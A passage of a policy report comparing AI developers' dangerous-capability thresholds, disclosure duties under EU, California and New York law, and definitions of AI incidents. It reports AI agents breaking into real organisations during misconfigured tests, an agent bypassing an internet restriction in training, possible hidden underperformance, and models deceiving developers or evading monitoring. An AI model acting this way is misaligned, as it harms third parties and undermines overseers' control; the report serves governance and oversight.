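The developers' thresholds match only loosely. A model that tripled the speed of AI research would pass Anthropic's threshold but would not, on speed alone, reach OpenAI's Critical level, which requires a fivefold increase. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, although its policy did not require this. The decision was cautious, but other developers cannot use it as a common standard because it did not follow a written rule.

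Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic added a clearer definition of its AI research threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, according to its notes on the change. OpenAI is rewriting its whole framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If a code only required each company to disclose when a model reached the company's own threshold, the company could change its duty by editing its policy.

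### One result, two labels

Suppose an evaluator recruits 20 small teams, each with one trained virologist but no world-leading specialist. The evaluator asks them to plan, on paper, how to develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. Ten teams have the model with its safeguards off, and ten have only the internet. Expert judges find that six of the teams with the model produced workable plans, compared with one of the teams without it. On all six of those teams, the virologist had to correct serious mistakes by the model.

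Under its framework, OpenAI would ask whether the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It could reasonably decide that the trial is evidence of capability at the Critical level, and would then have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level.

By contrast, Anthropic would classify a model as CB-2 only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The virologists in the trial had to fix the plans, so the model did not replace even them. Anthropic could therefore label it CB-1. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification, but under the earlier wording, which concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, the same result would have been strong evidence for CB-2.

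Both companies would be reading their own policies correctly. But if a code required disclosure at each developer's highest biological threshold, OpenAI would have to report the model to an authority and Anthropic would not. A similar case arose in June 2026, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but still placed it below CB-2. Anthropic conceded that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

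### The ratings of Astra and Claude Opus

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack on 1 September 2026. It based the rating mainly on the browser attack and a second attack in which Astra, starting from an ordinary user's account, took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found less than the experts did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since the targets differed and neither OpenAI nor Irregular has published a common definition of "hardened". OpenAI's threshold also refers to "many" critical systems, while the experts' published examples cover one browser and one operating system. A strict reader could have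 stopped at the High label. OpenAI used the overall judgement its framework allows to choose the more cautious label, but a company under commercial pressure could use that latitude to be less cautious.

OpenAI still launched Astra two days after announcing the "Critical" rating. It had delayed parts of the model's development and strengthened its safeguards, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. The rating described what Astra could do, and OpenAI decided separately that the remaining risk was acceptable.

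OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests for helping novices and on none of the four for designing new threats. OpenAI calls the marks on three of the new-threat tests preliminary and set them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts.

Anthropic reached a similar result for Claude Opus 5, which it treated as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in September. Astra's "Critical" label and Opus's "CB-1" label refer to different domains, so they don't show that Astra is far more dangerous across the board. For biological weapons, both companies found that their models might help people make known weapons but had not been shown to reach the level for new ones.

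Outsiders have trouble checking the negative part of such a finding. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, noted that the conclusion depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was from May 2026.

### Cases that strain the definition

Defenders also want the skill that led to Astra's Critical rating. After the experiments, OpenAI had Astra write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, then sent them to the software's maintainers. A definition that exempted useful capabilities would exempt nearly all cyber capabilities and many biological ones. The benefit to defenders is a reason to give them access, but it does not make the capability less dangerous when others have it.

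Some capabilities appear only when a model has the right tools. OpenAI's framework applies its Critical cyber threshold to a "tool-augmented" model, although the company left that phrase out when it restated the threshold in August and September. The World Internet Conference writers likewise describe a frontier that shifts with a system's tools, permissions and surroundings. A developer should test with the best tools an attacker could plausibly obtain, and test again when better ones appear, because new tools can make a harmless model dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed.

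Developers often cannot say for certain whether a model has reached a threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring before it confirmed the rating, 25 days after the announcement. Anthropic had taken a similar approach to biological risk in 2025. According to the *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the level of help it was worried about, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards meant for that level.

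Disclosure at this stage gives an authority time to prepare, and a false alarm does much less harm than it would if developers had to stop development. But the "cannot rule out" standard gets easier to meet as tests become too easy for new models. A developer that tested badly could rule out nothing, and an authority might receive the same warning about every release. The standard needs a further condition, such as positive results on tests that experts consider informative.

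A code should still count a capability as dangerous when someone has already released an open-weight model that has it, but should let that release influence the safeguards. A developer might argue that its own model adds no danger, since anyone can download the other one and nobody can recall it. OpenAI's framework sensibly uses the tools of 2021, without frontier AI, as its baseline, so a rival's release does not change whether a capability counts. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response, but only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Developers of open-weight models would also have to test more aggressively, by retraining the model as an attacker would, because users can remove its refusals.

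### Wording for a common trigger

No company's threshold could simply be copied into an international code. OpenAI's cyber wording comes closest, because it describes what the model does and how much human help it needs, but "hardened" and "many" are too vague for two companies to apply in the same way. Google DeepMind's phrase about additional expected harm has the opposite weakness. It gets at what matters, but a developer has to estimate how attackers will behave before it can apply it. A trigger could instead read roughly as follows:

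A developer must disclose when informative tests show, or give good reason to suspect, that a model can do any of the following with its safeguards off and with the tools, time and retraining available to a capable attacker:

- find unknown flaws in fully updated, widely used software and turn them into working attacks without human guidance;
- substantially improve a novice's chance of making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with using the internet without AI;
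- substantially improve an expert team's chance of developing a new one;
- evade monitoring and keep operating after the people responsible for it have tried to stop it.

This wording would cover Astra from 7 August at the latest. It would also cover the model in the invented trial at both companies, because the test is how much the model helped, not whether it replaced a specialist. The wording does not depend on the model's usual behaviour or the quality of the developer's filters. It also applies before release, which should be feasible because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from training to public deployment.

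The parties would still have to agree on tests that put a number on "substantially", and they could not keep the same tests for long. OpenAI has retired several in a single year because its models had outgrown them, and a published test can leak into the next model's training data. Bommasani and colleagues advise that governments should be able to replace the measure used in a legal threshold as well as the number, and this applies here too. The code could list the capabilities in its main text and put the tests in an annex, which a technical body could revise every few months without the signatories renegotiating the code.

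## What developers would disclose, to whom and when

Once a model meets a trigger like the one proposed above, its developer needs to know what to report, to whom and by when. Laws in the European Union, California and New York specify much of this for the companies they cover. But all three require the fullest report only at release, when the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

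### What a disclosure would contain

A disclosure should start with the test results, including the bad ones. The developer should also explain its methods, including which version of the model it tested, what tools the model had, how long it ran and whether its safeguards were on.

The developer should then describe the safeguards that users will encounter and how far its testers got in trying to defeat them. It should disclose the known limits of its testing, such as tests it skipped, tests that are now too easy for the model, and abilities its testers may have failed to bring out. Finally, it should say who decided to release the model and why, including why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Outsiders need these reasons to judge the decision, even if they trust every test result.

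### Who would see which parts

Publishing everything would be dangerous. Under tiered disclosure, each audience gets as much detail as it needs and can keep safe. The division could look like this:

| Content | Public | Government authority | Independent evaluators | Other developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test results | Main findings and level of danger | Full results | Full results, after their own tests | Warning that the capability exists |
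| Methods | Type of test, tools and time | Complete procedures | Complete procedures and the model itself | Test designs that do not reveal an attack |
| Safeguards | General description | Details, including known ways around them | Details, and a version with safeguards off | Tricks that may also work on their models |
| Known limits | Main gaps | All gaps | All gaps | Gaps common to everyone's tests |
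| Reasons for release | Summary | Full record of the decision | Full record of the decision | Public summary |

Evaluators should run their own tests before reading the developer's results, or they may test only what the developer has already tested. Rival developers need the least detail, but they need to hear quickly about tricks that get past a model's refusals, since these often work on other models.

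Businesses that build products on a model are a fifth audience. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that, under the EU's code of practice, a developer has 14 days to give such a business the documentation it asks for. In the invented case from earlier, the haulage company would have benefited from a warning that the model could break into office networks without human help.

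### Why internal use matters

The code could require developers to disclose during training, when an early test first suggests a dangerous capability, before their staff start using the model, at release, or after a material change such as further training or the addition of powerful new tools. Release is the easiest deadline to enforce because it is public, but disclosure at that point may come too late for an authority to prevent harm.

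Suppose a developer lets its staff use a new model from 1 February and releases it on 1 July. For five months the public knows nothing about the model, although many of its dangers already exist. Someone could steal it. Staff may run it with fewer safeguards than customers will get, and may let it work on the company's own code, including the software that monitors it. It could escape from a test and break into someone else's network, as other models did in 2026. If it speeds up the company's research, a more capable successor may be in training before the first report appears.

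A developer may worry that an authority will hold it to early results that later change. The EU's code addresses this concern by recognizing that what companies tell the regulator about future developments may change.

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives the details for models that pose systemic risk.

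A company that signs the code must first finalise its safety framework, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The framework sets out the company's risk levels, the safeguards each level requires, and whether governments have any influence on its decisions to go ahead.

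The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has already reached. This can give the AI Office advance warning of a dangerous capability. The estimate may be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, so a cautious company could make it too vague to be useful, but the company must explain its assumptions.

During development, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies. It can base these points on elapsed time, computing power used, stage of development or wider access. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment, but doesn't by itself require an immediate report.

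Before release, the company must carry out a full risk assessment. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report covering the risks it identified, its analysis of them and its safeguards. In the example, this report could arrive as late as the end of June. If the company kept the model for its own use, it might never have to send the report.

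After release, the company reviews its framework at least every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate, for example after a serious incident, a near miss or a material change in a model's capabilities.

The public is entitled to much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu notes an exception for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". Smaller companies may also be exempt from some reporting. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still report its measures to the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

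Other countries don't automatically benefit from the documentation that companies prepare for European customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that a company can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the model itself doesn't have to change. If so, an international code could help with little extra work, since the full documentation would already exist and signatory governments would only need the right to read it.

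### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties.

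California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Information doesn't count if people can already find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answers.

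A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of internal use. It reviews the framework every year, and if it makes a material change it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report mostly covers the model's intended uses, its languages and any restrictions, with little about danger. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside involvement and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card can serve as the report. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release, so a company can seek outside tests without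 publishing early.

A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The office restricts access to people who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the public-records law. In the example, the office would probably receive a summary by about the start of May, two months before the public learned anything.

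A company that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Because the penalty can now apply to misleading claims in a system card, other governments have a reason to trust what they read there.

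### New York

New York copied most of California's disclosure rules into its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk are the same. However, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) made several duties stricter.

New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, while California requires it only to describe its approach. Developers in New York also can't choose their own timetable for internal-use summaries, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any alternative to the three-month schedule. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. New York's penalties are up to $1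 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York also requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that fails to register risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue. The office's power to add reporting or publication requirements by regulation may matter more in the long run, because the office can respond to a new kind of test without waiting for the legislature. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

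The office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between American states. An international code would need a similar channel between countries, because neither California nor New York expressly provides for sending these summaries abroad.

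### Dangerous details, trade secrets and unwelcome results

A full account of a dangerous capability could teach someone to use it. If OpenAI had published every step of Astra's attack on the browser, criminals could have copied it before the maintainers fixed the flaws. Tiered access mostly solves this problem. The public learns that the model can attack a modern browser, the maintainers receive details of the flaws, and only the authority and the evaluators see the full record. Both American laws also let developers redact published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity or national security.

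Even with tiered disclosure, the public part carries risk, because attackers who learn that a model has a dangerous capability know which model is worth stealing or tricking. The confidential part carries risks too. An authority that collects such records becomes a target for spies, and a government that learns of an unknown software flaw might keep it for its own intelligence service instead of having it fixed. A code could require developers to report such flaws to the software's maintainers first. It could also have officials read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises without taking copies.

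Trade secrets should be easier to protect, since a disclosure can leave out how the company trained the model. California and New York allow developers to redact trade secrets. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send it to anyone. A company could therefore label an embarrassing result a trade secret and be caught only if the attorney general investigated. The EU avoids this weakness by having companies give the AI Office an unredacted framework under confidentiality rules.

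Even so, a company may not trust every authority that takes part in an international code. It might reasonably hesitate to send its results to a government that funds a competitor. Tiering helps only if the signatories can agree on a short list of authorities that all the companies trust, perhaps starting with authorities that already test models.

The most difficult objection is that developers may test less if they have to show the results. Tiered access doesn't remove this problem, because a company may fear the regulator more than the public. California requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The company might breach its own framework by not testing, but it wrote the framework and could have promised fewer tests.

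To prevent this, a code would have to require testing, as the EU does with its full assessment before release. It could set a short list of required tests and make developers declare any they skipped. It should also treat bad results as routine and punish developers only for concealing them. Outside testing would also help, because a company gains little by avoiding a test that someone else will run.

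### Who checks a disclosure

Government institutes have been testing unreleased models since at least 2024. In August that year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. Britain's institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. An institute can run the same tests on several companies' models and draw on classified knowledge that the companies lack.

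Most countries are much less equipped to check disclosures. Schwab and colleagues looked at 19 countries and the EU, none of them home to a frontier developer by their definition. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and judged most of them weaker in evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. It recommends coordinating evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Under a code, this could mean a few capable institutes checking disclosures for all the signatories.

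In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, ask staff to repeat a suspicious test, and compare the published reasons for releasing the model with the discussion that led to the decision. A visiting team with a week's access could do little of this. But the company would still control which systems the evaluators saw, and evaluators who work beside its staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. A code should therefore give evaluators the right to tell the authority what they find without asking the company first.

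Evaluators also need the right version of the model. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that the EU's code requires free access for external evaluators, including access to the model's written reasoning. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours to protect researchers without a contract from legal action for testing in good faith. More access also brings more risk, so outside evaluators need secure test environments as much as developers do. Schwab and colleagues report that in 2026 Britain's institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

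American states are adding their own checks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced systems and help to review companies' frameworks, and that Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027. New York's attorney general has set up an enforcement unit and encouraged AI employees to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Employees may be the only people who know about a test that their company did not disclose. SB 53 protects those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, but an engineer elsewhere in the company must rely on more general laws.

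### The American block on British testing

In autumn 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute temporarily lost early access to new American models because of a decision in Washington. Accounts differ on how firm the decision was. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* describes a request to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. In a Bloomberg account carried in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the administration told the two companies to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic complied and stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

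The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the decision, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the next day that access would continue. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet it lost access to an important one even though no company had decided to become more secretive. A code that bound only developers would not have helped, since a company can hardly defy its own government to keep a voluntary promise. States that joined a code would have to promise not to obstruct disclosure to one another's institutes, or at least to limit any delay for security reasons to a fixed number of days.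 The United States, whose decisions matter most, has not signed the Paris Call, so at present such a promise would not cover it.

### A one-page disclosure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has published enough about GPT-6 Astra to fill in most of a disclosure. The table below is based on the transparency report that California requires and adds entries for internal use, known limits and reasons for release.

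| Entry | What OpenAI has published | What is missing or unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Warning of a possible Critical rating on 7 August 2026; rating on 1 September; launch on 3 September | – |
| Cyber results | Critical. Built a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours | Evidence on "many" critical systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires |
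| Biology results | High. Scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, against 22.1% for human virologists | A score free of refusals on weapons-related know-how, where the result is 63.33% or 90% depending on how refusals count |
| Methods | For the browser attack: source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, with no ideas from the experts | – |
| Outside evaluators | Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. SecureBio tested a version trained not to refuse | A common definition of "hardened", to reconcile Irregular's finding with OpenAI's |
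| Safeguards | Stronger safeguards than before, and advanced cyber functions only for a small group | – |
| Internal use | Paused work that fell short of stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring | Any summary of internal-use risk sent to California, which is confidential |
| Known limits | Results are a lower bound, and OpenAI probably could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance | A test that would show whether Astra hides abilities |
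| Reasons for release | OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable | A shared standard for acceptable risk |

This is a fairly good disclosure. OpenAI warned the public 27 days before launch, although California would have let it wait until launch day, and it published results that reflect badly on its own tests.

Tiered access could fill only some of the gaps. An authority could read the internal-use summary and ask OpenAI to repeat the biology questions on a version that doesn't refuse. Even with full access, developers and governments would have to agree on a definition of "hardened" and a standard for acceptable risk. Developing a reliable test for hidden abilities requires more research, so for now a developer can only admit that it doesn't have one.

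## What counts as an AI incident

A developer discloses what a model could do, and reports an incident after something has gone wrong. The duty to report therefore depends on how "incident" is defined. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (July 2025) noted that there was no consensus definition. A year later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still found the definitions inconsistent. In 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 clearly required anyone to report the break-ins.

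### Four definitions

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) gives the broadest official definition. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An incident counts as serious only if the harm is serious, such as a death.

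The OECD calls an event a hazard if it has not caused harm but "could plausibly" do so, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. The OECD's experts spent over 18 months on these terms and deliberately left each country free to choose which incidents to cover, according to its own account, *Name it to tame it*.

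The EU's AI Act covers only a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), which quotes the definition, complains that many of its terms are vague or undefined. On a literal reading, a power cut that engineers repaired within a day would not be irreversible, however many people it affected. The Act also describes a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" without defining "incident".

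*Article 73* of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems already on the EU market to report serious incidents. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. The European Commission (2025) left that duty out of its draft guidance on serious incidents. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives the details. Signatories must report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including training and testing, even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was involved.

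The chapter also sets a deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. But the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict, and the Act does not list a cybersecurity breach as a harm. A company could therefore argue that a break-in without serious damage is not a serious incident.

California uses the term "critical safety incident". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers four kinds of event:

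- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or copies them out without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm;
- people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

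Under California's law, stealing a model's parameters is a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt as a result. The legislature seems to have intended this, since a California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". Only the deception clause still covers events that harm nobody.

New York adopted California's definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's bill had tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but not its definition of an incident.

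The AI Incident Database, a public archive, has the lowest threshold for what counts as an incident. It can include more cases because it imposes no legal duties. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. An allegation is enough because the editors do not judge whether every claim is true. They count financial loss, damage to reputation and interference with civil liberties as harm. To decide whether AI was a cause, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

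| Element | OECD incident | EU AI Act serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident | AI Incident Database incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual or possible harm | Actual; possible harm makes a hazard | Actual | Actual, except for deception of the developer | Actual or narrowly avoided; an allegation is enough |
| Type of harm | Health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities, environment | Health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Death and injury; property damage only on a catastrophic scale | People, property and environment, read broadly |
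| Severity | No minimum | Serious harm, any death, or any breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | Any injury for stolen parameters or loss of control; otherwise catastrophic | More than ordinary inconvenience |
| Causal link | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect | The event causes the harm, or the model materially contributes to it | The harm would probably not have happened in the same way without AI |
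| Events in a laboratory | Count if they cause harm, since "development" is covered | Excluded for high-risk systems not yet on the market; included under the code of practice | Count, including internal use, except for deception in a test designed to elicit it | The definition does not require the system to be on the market |

### Vulnerabilities, misuse, near misses and test results

A vulnerability is a weakness that has not yet led to harm. In the invented case of the haulage company, whose agent copied a supplier's passwords, the open connection between the two networks was a vulnerability before the agent used it. Atherton and McGregor file such concerns as "issues", separately from incidents. Developers should fix vulnerabilities and warn one another about them, but if they reported each one to an authority as an incident, the authority would soon have more reports than it could read.

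Misuse can cause an incident. The supplier would be no better off if a thief had directed the agent to the passwords than if the agent had found them by itself. But definitions differ on whether to include misuse, as 36 experts from 12 countries observed at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025. According to The Future Society's summary of their discussion, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, some definitions cover only accidents and malfunctions, while others include deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. A definition that excluded misuse would miss the espionage campaigns that state-sponsored attackers ran with AI tools in late 2025.

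A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a firewall blocked the haulage company's agent. The AI Incident Database uses a narrower category, "near harm", which requires that something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't, because its safeguard worked. This rule is sensible for an archive of public events but suits frontier models less well, because an authority would want to know how often only a developer's last safeguard worked.

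A dangerous test result reveals an ability or a tendency without affecting anything outside the test. When GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoys in OpenAI's simulated tests, it put no outside system at risk, so the result falls under the duty to disclose. But if the test environment is mistakenly connected to the internet, the same behaviour can do real damage. Several of the 2026 cases happened this way.

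### The cases of 2026

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports the clearest case of an AI incident, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest breach was in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

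Other cases arose in tests that Irregular, which also tested Astra, ran on models from Google and Meta. Meta is one of the companies that have disclosed break-ins.

Schwab and colleagues report 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 evaluation runs at Britain's AI Security Institute. It is unsettled whether these count as one incident, 10 or 19, and Sidhu and colleagues list this kind of counting among the field's open problems. The same question arises for Anthropic, whose models entered three organisations in related tests.

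The mildest case took place on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped the run, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

In the table below, "reportable" means that an event meets the definition, although only the EU and California attach a legal duty to theirs.

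| Case | OECD incident | EU AI Act serious incident | SB 53 critical safety incident | AI Incident Database incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: three organisations entered | Reportable: harm to property, with no minimum severity | Unclear: was the harm to property "serious"? | Not reportable: no reported injury or catastrophic loss, and a misconfigured test is not deception | Reportable: harm to property |
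| Meta and Google: tests run by Irregular | Unclear: is entry without damage "harm to property"? | Unclear: the same doubt, and the harm must be serious | Not reportable: no reported injury, and the deception clause protects only the developer's controls | Unclear: was there harm, or a chain of events that nearly led to it? |
| UK institute: 10 of 122 runs | Unclear: an incident if harm followed, otherwise at most a hazard | Not reportable: no reported serious harm | Not reportable: the controls were the institute's, not the developer's | Unclear: a near harm needs an outside factor that prevented it |
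| OpenAI: training run of 20 September | Not reportable: no harm, so at most a hazard | Not reportable: no harm | Unclear: was it "deceptive", and did it show materially higher catastrophic risk? | Not reportable: the query did not come close to causing harm |

No case is clearly reportable under either law. SB 53 produces the oddest results, because it excludes Anthropic's case, which had at least three victims, and the only case it might cover is OpenAI's, which had no known victim. Lawmakers were rightly worried about models that deceive their developers, but a model can also do a lot of damage without deceiving anyone, for example when a badly set up test leads it to attack the wrong target.

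The deception clause also leaves a gap around outside testing. It covers only deception "against the frontier developer", so it would not apply to a model that fooled monitors run by Irregular or the British institute. Governments want more independent testing, and as they get it, more of the worrying behaviour will fall outside California's definition.

More facts could change the outcome for Anthropic under the EU's definition. If the organisations' systems held personal data, the break-ins might have breached data-protection duties, which EU law treats as protecting a fundamental right. The Act's definition covers breaches of such duties even if the harm isn't serious. For a signatory of the code of practice, the code's reference to cyberattacks would be another reason to report. Whether a company reported the case would probably depend on how cautious its lawyers were.

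### Whether near misses should count

The best argument for counting near misses as incidents is that they provide the most information for the least harm. OpenAI's case in September harmed nobody but showed that a restriction on internet access could fail, which is useful to every company that uses a similar one. Near misses should also be more common than disasters, so patterns emerge sooner. If authorities start collecting reports only after the first catastrophe, they will have no earlier ones to compare it with.

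Aviation and other hazardous industries already collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires near-miss reporting. There is also no mechanism for adding up related events that are each too small to report. The Future Society points out that dangerous behaviour often first appears when a company uses a model internally, so near misses at that stage could be a warning of harm before the public gets access.

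One objection is that authorities could not cope with the number of reports. Schwab and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and it includes only cases that became public. Near misses inside companies could be far more numerous. If unsanctioned actions occurred in 8% of runs, as in the British institute's tests, a developer would have about 800 to report from 10,000 runs. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people still have to sort and confirm the alerts from monitoring software, which already takes considerable effort.

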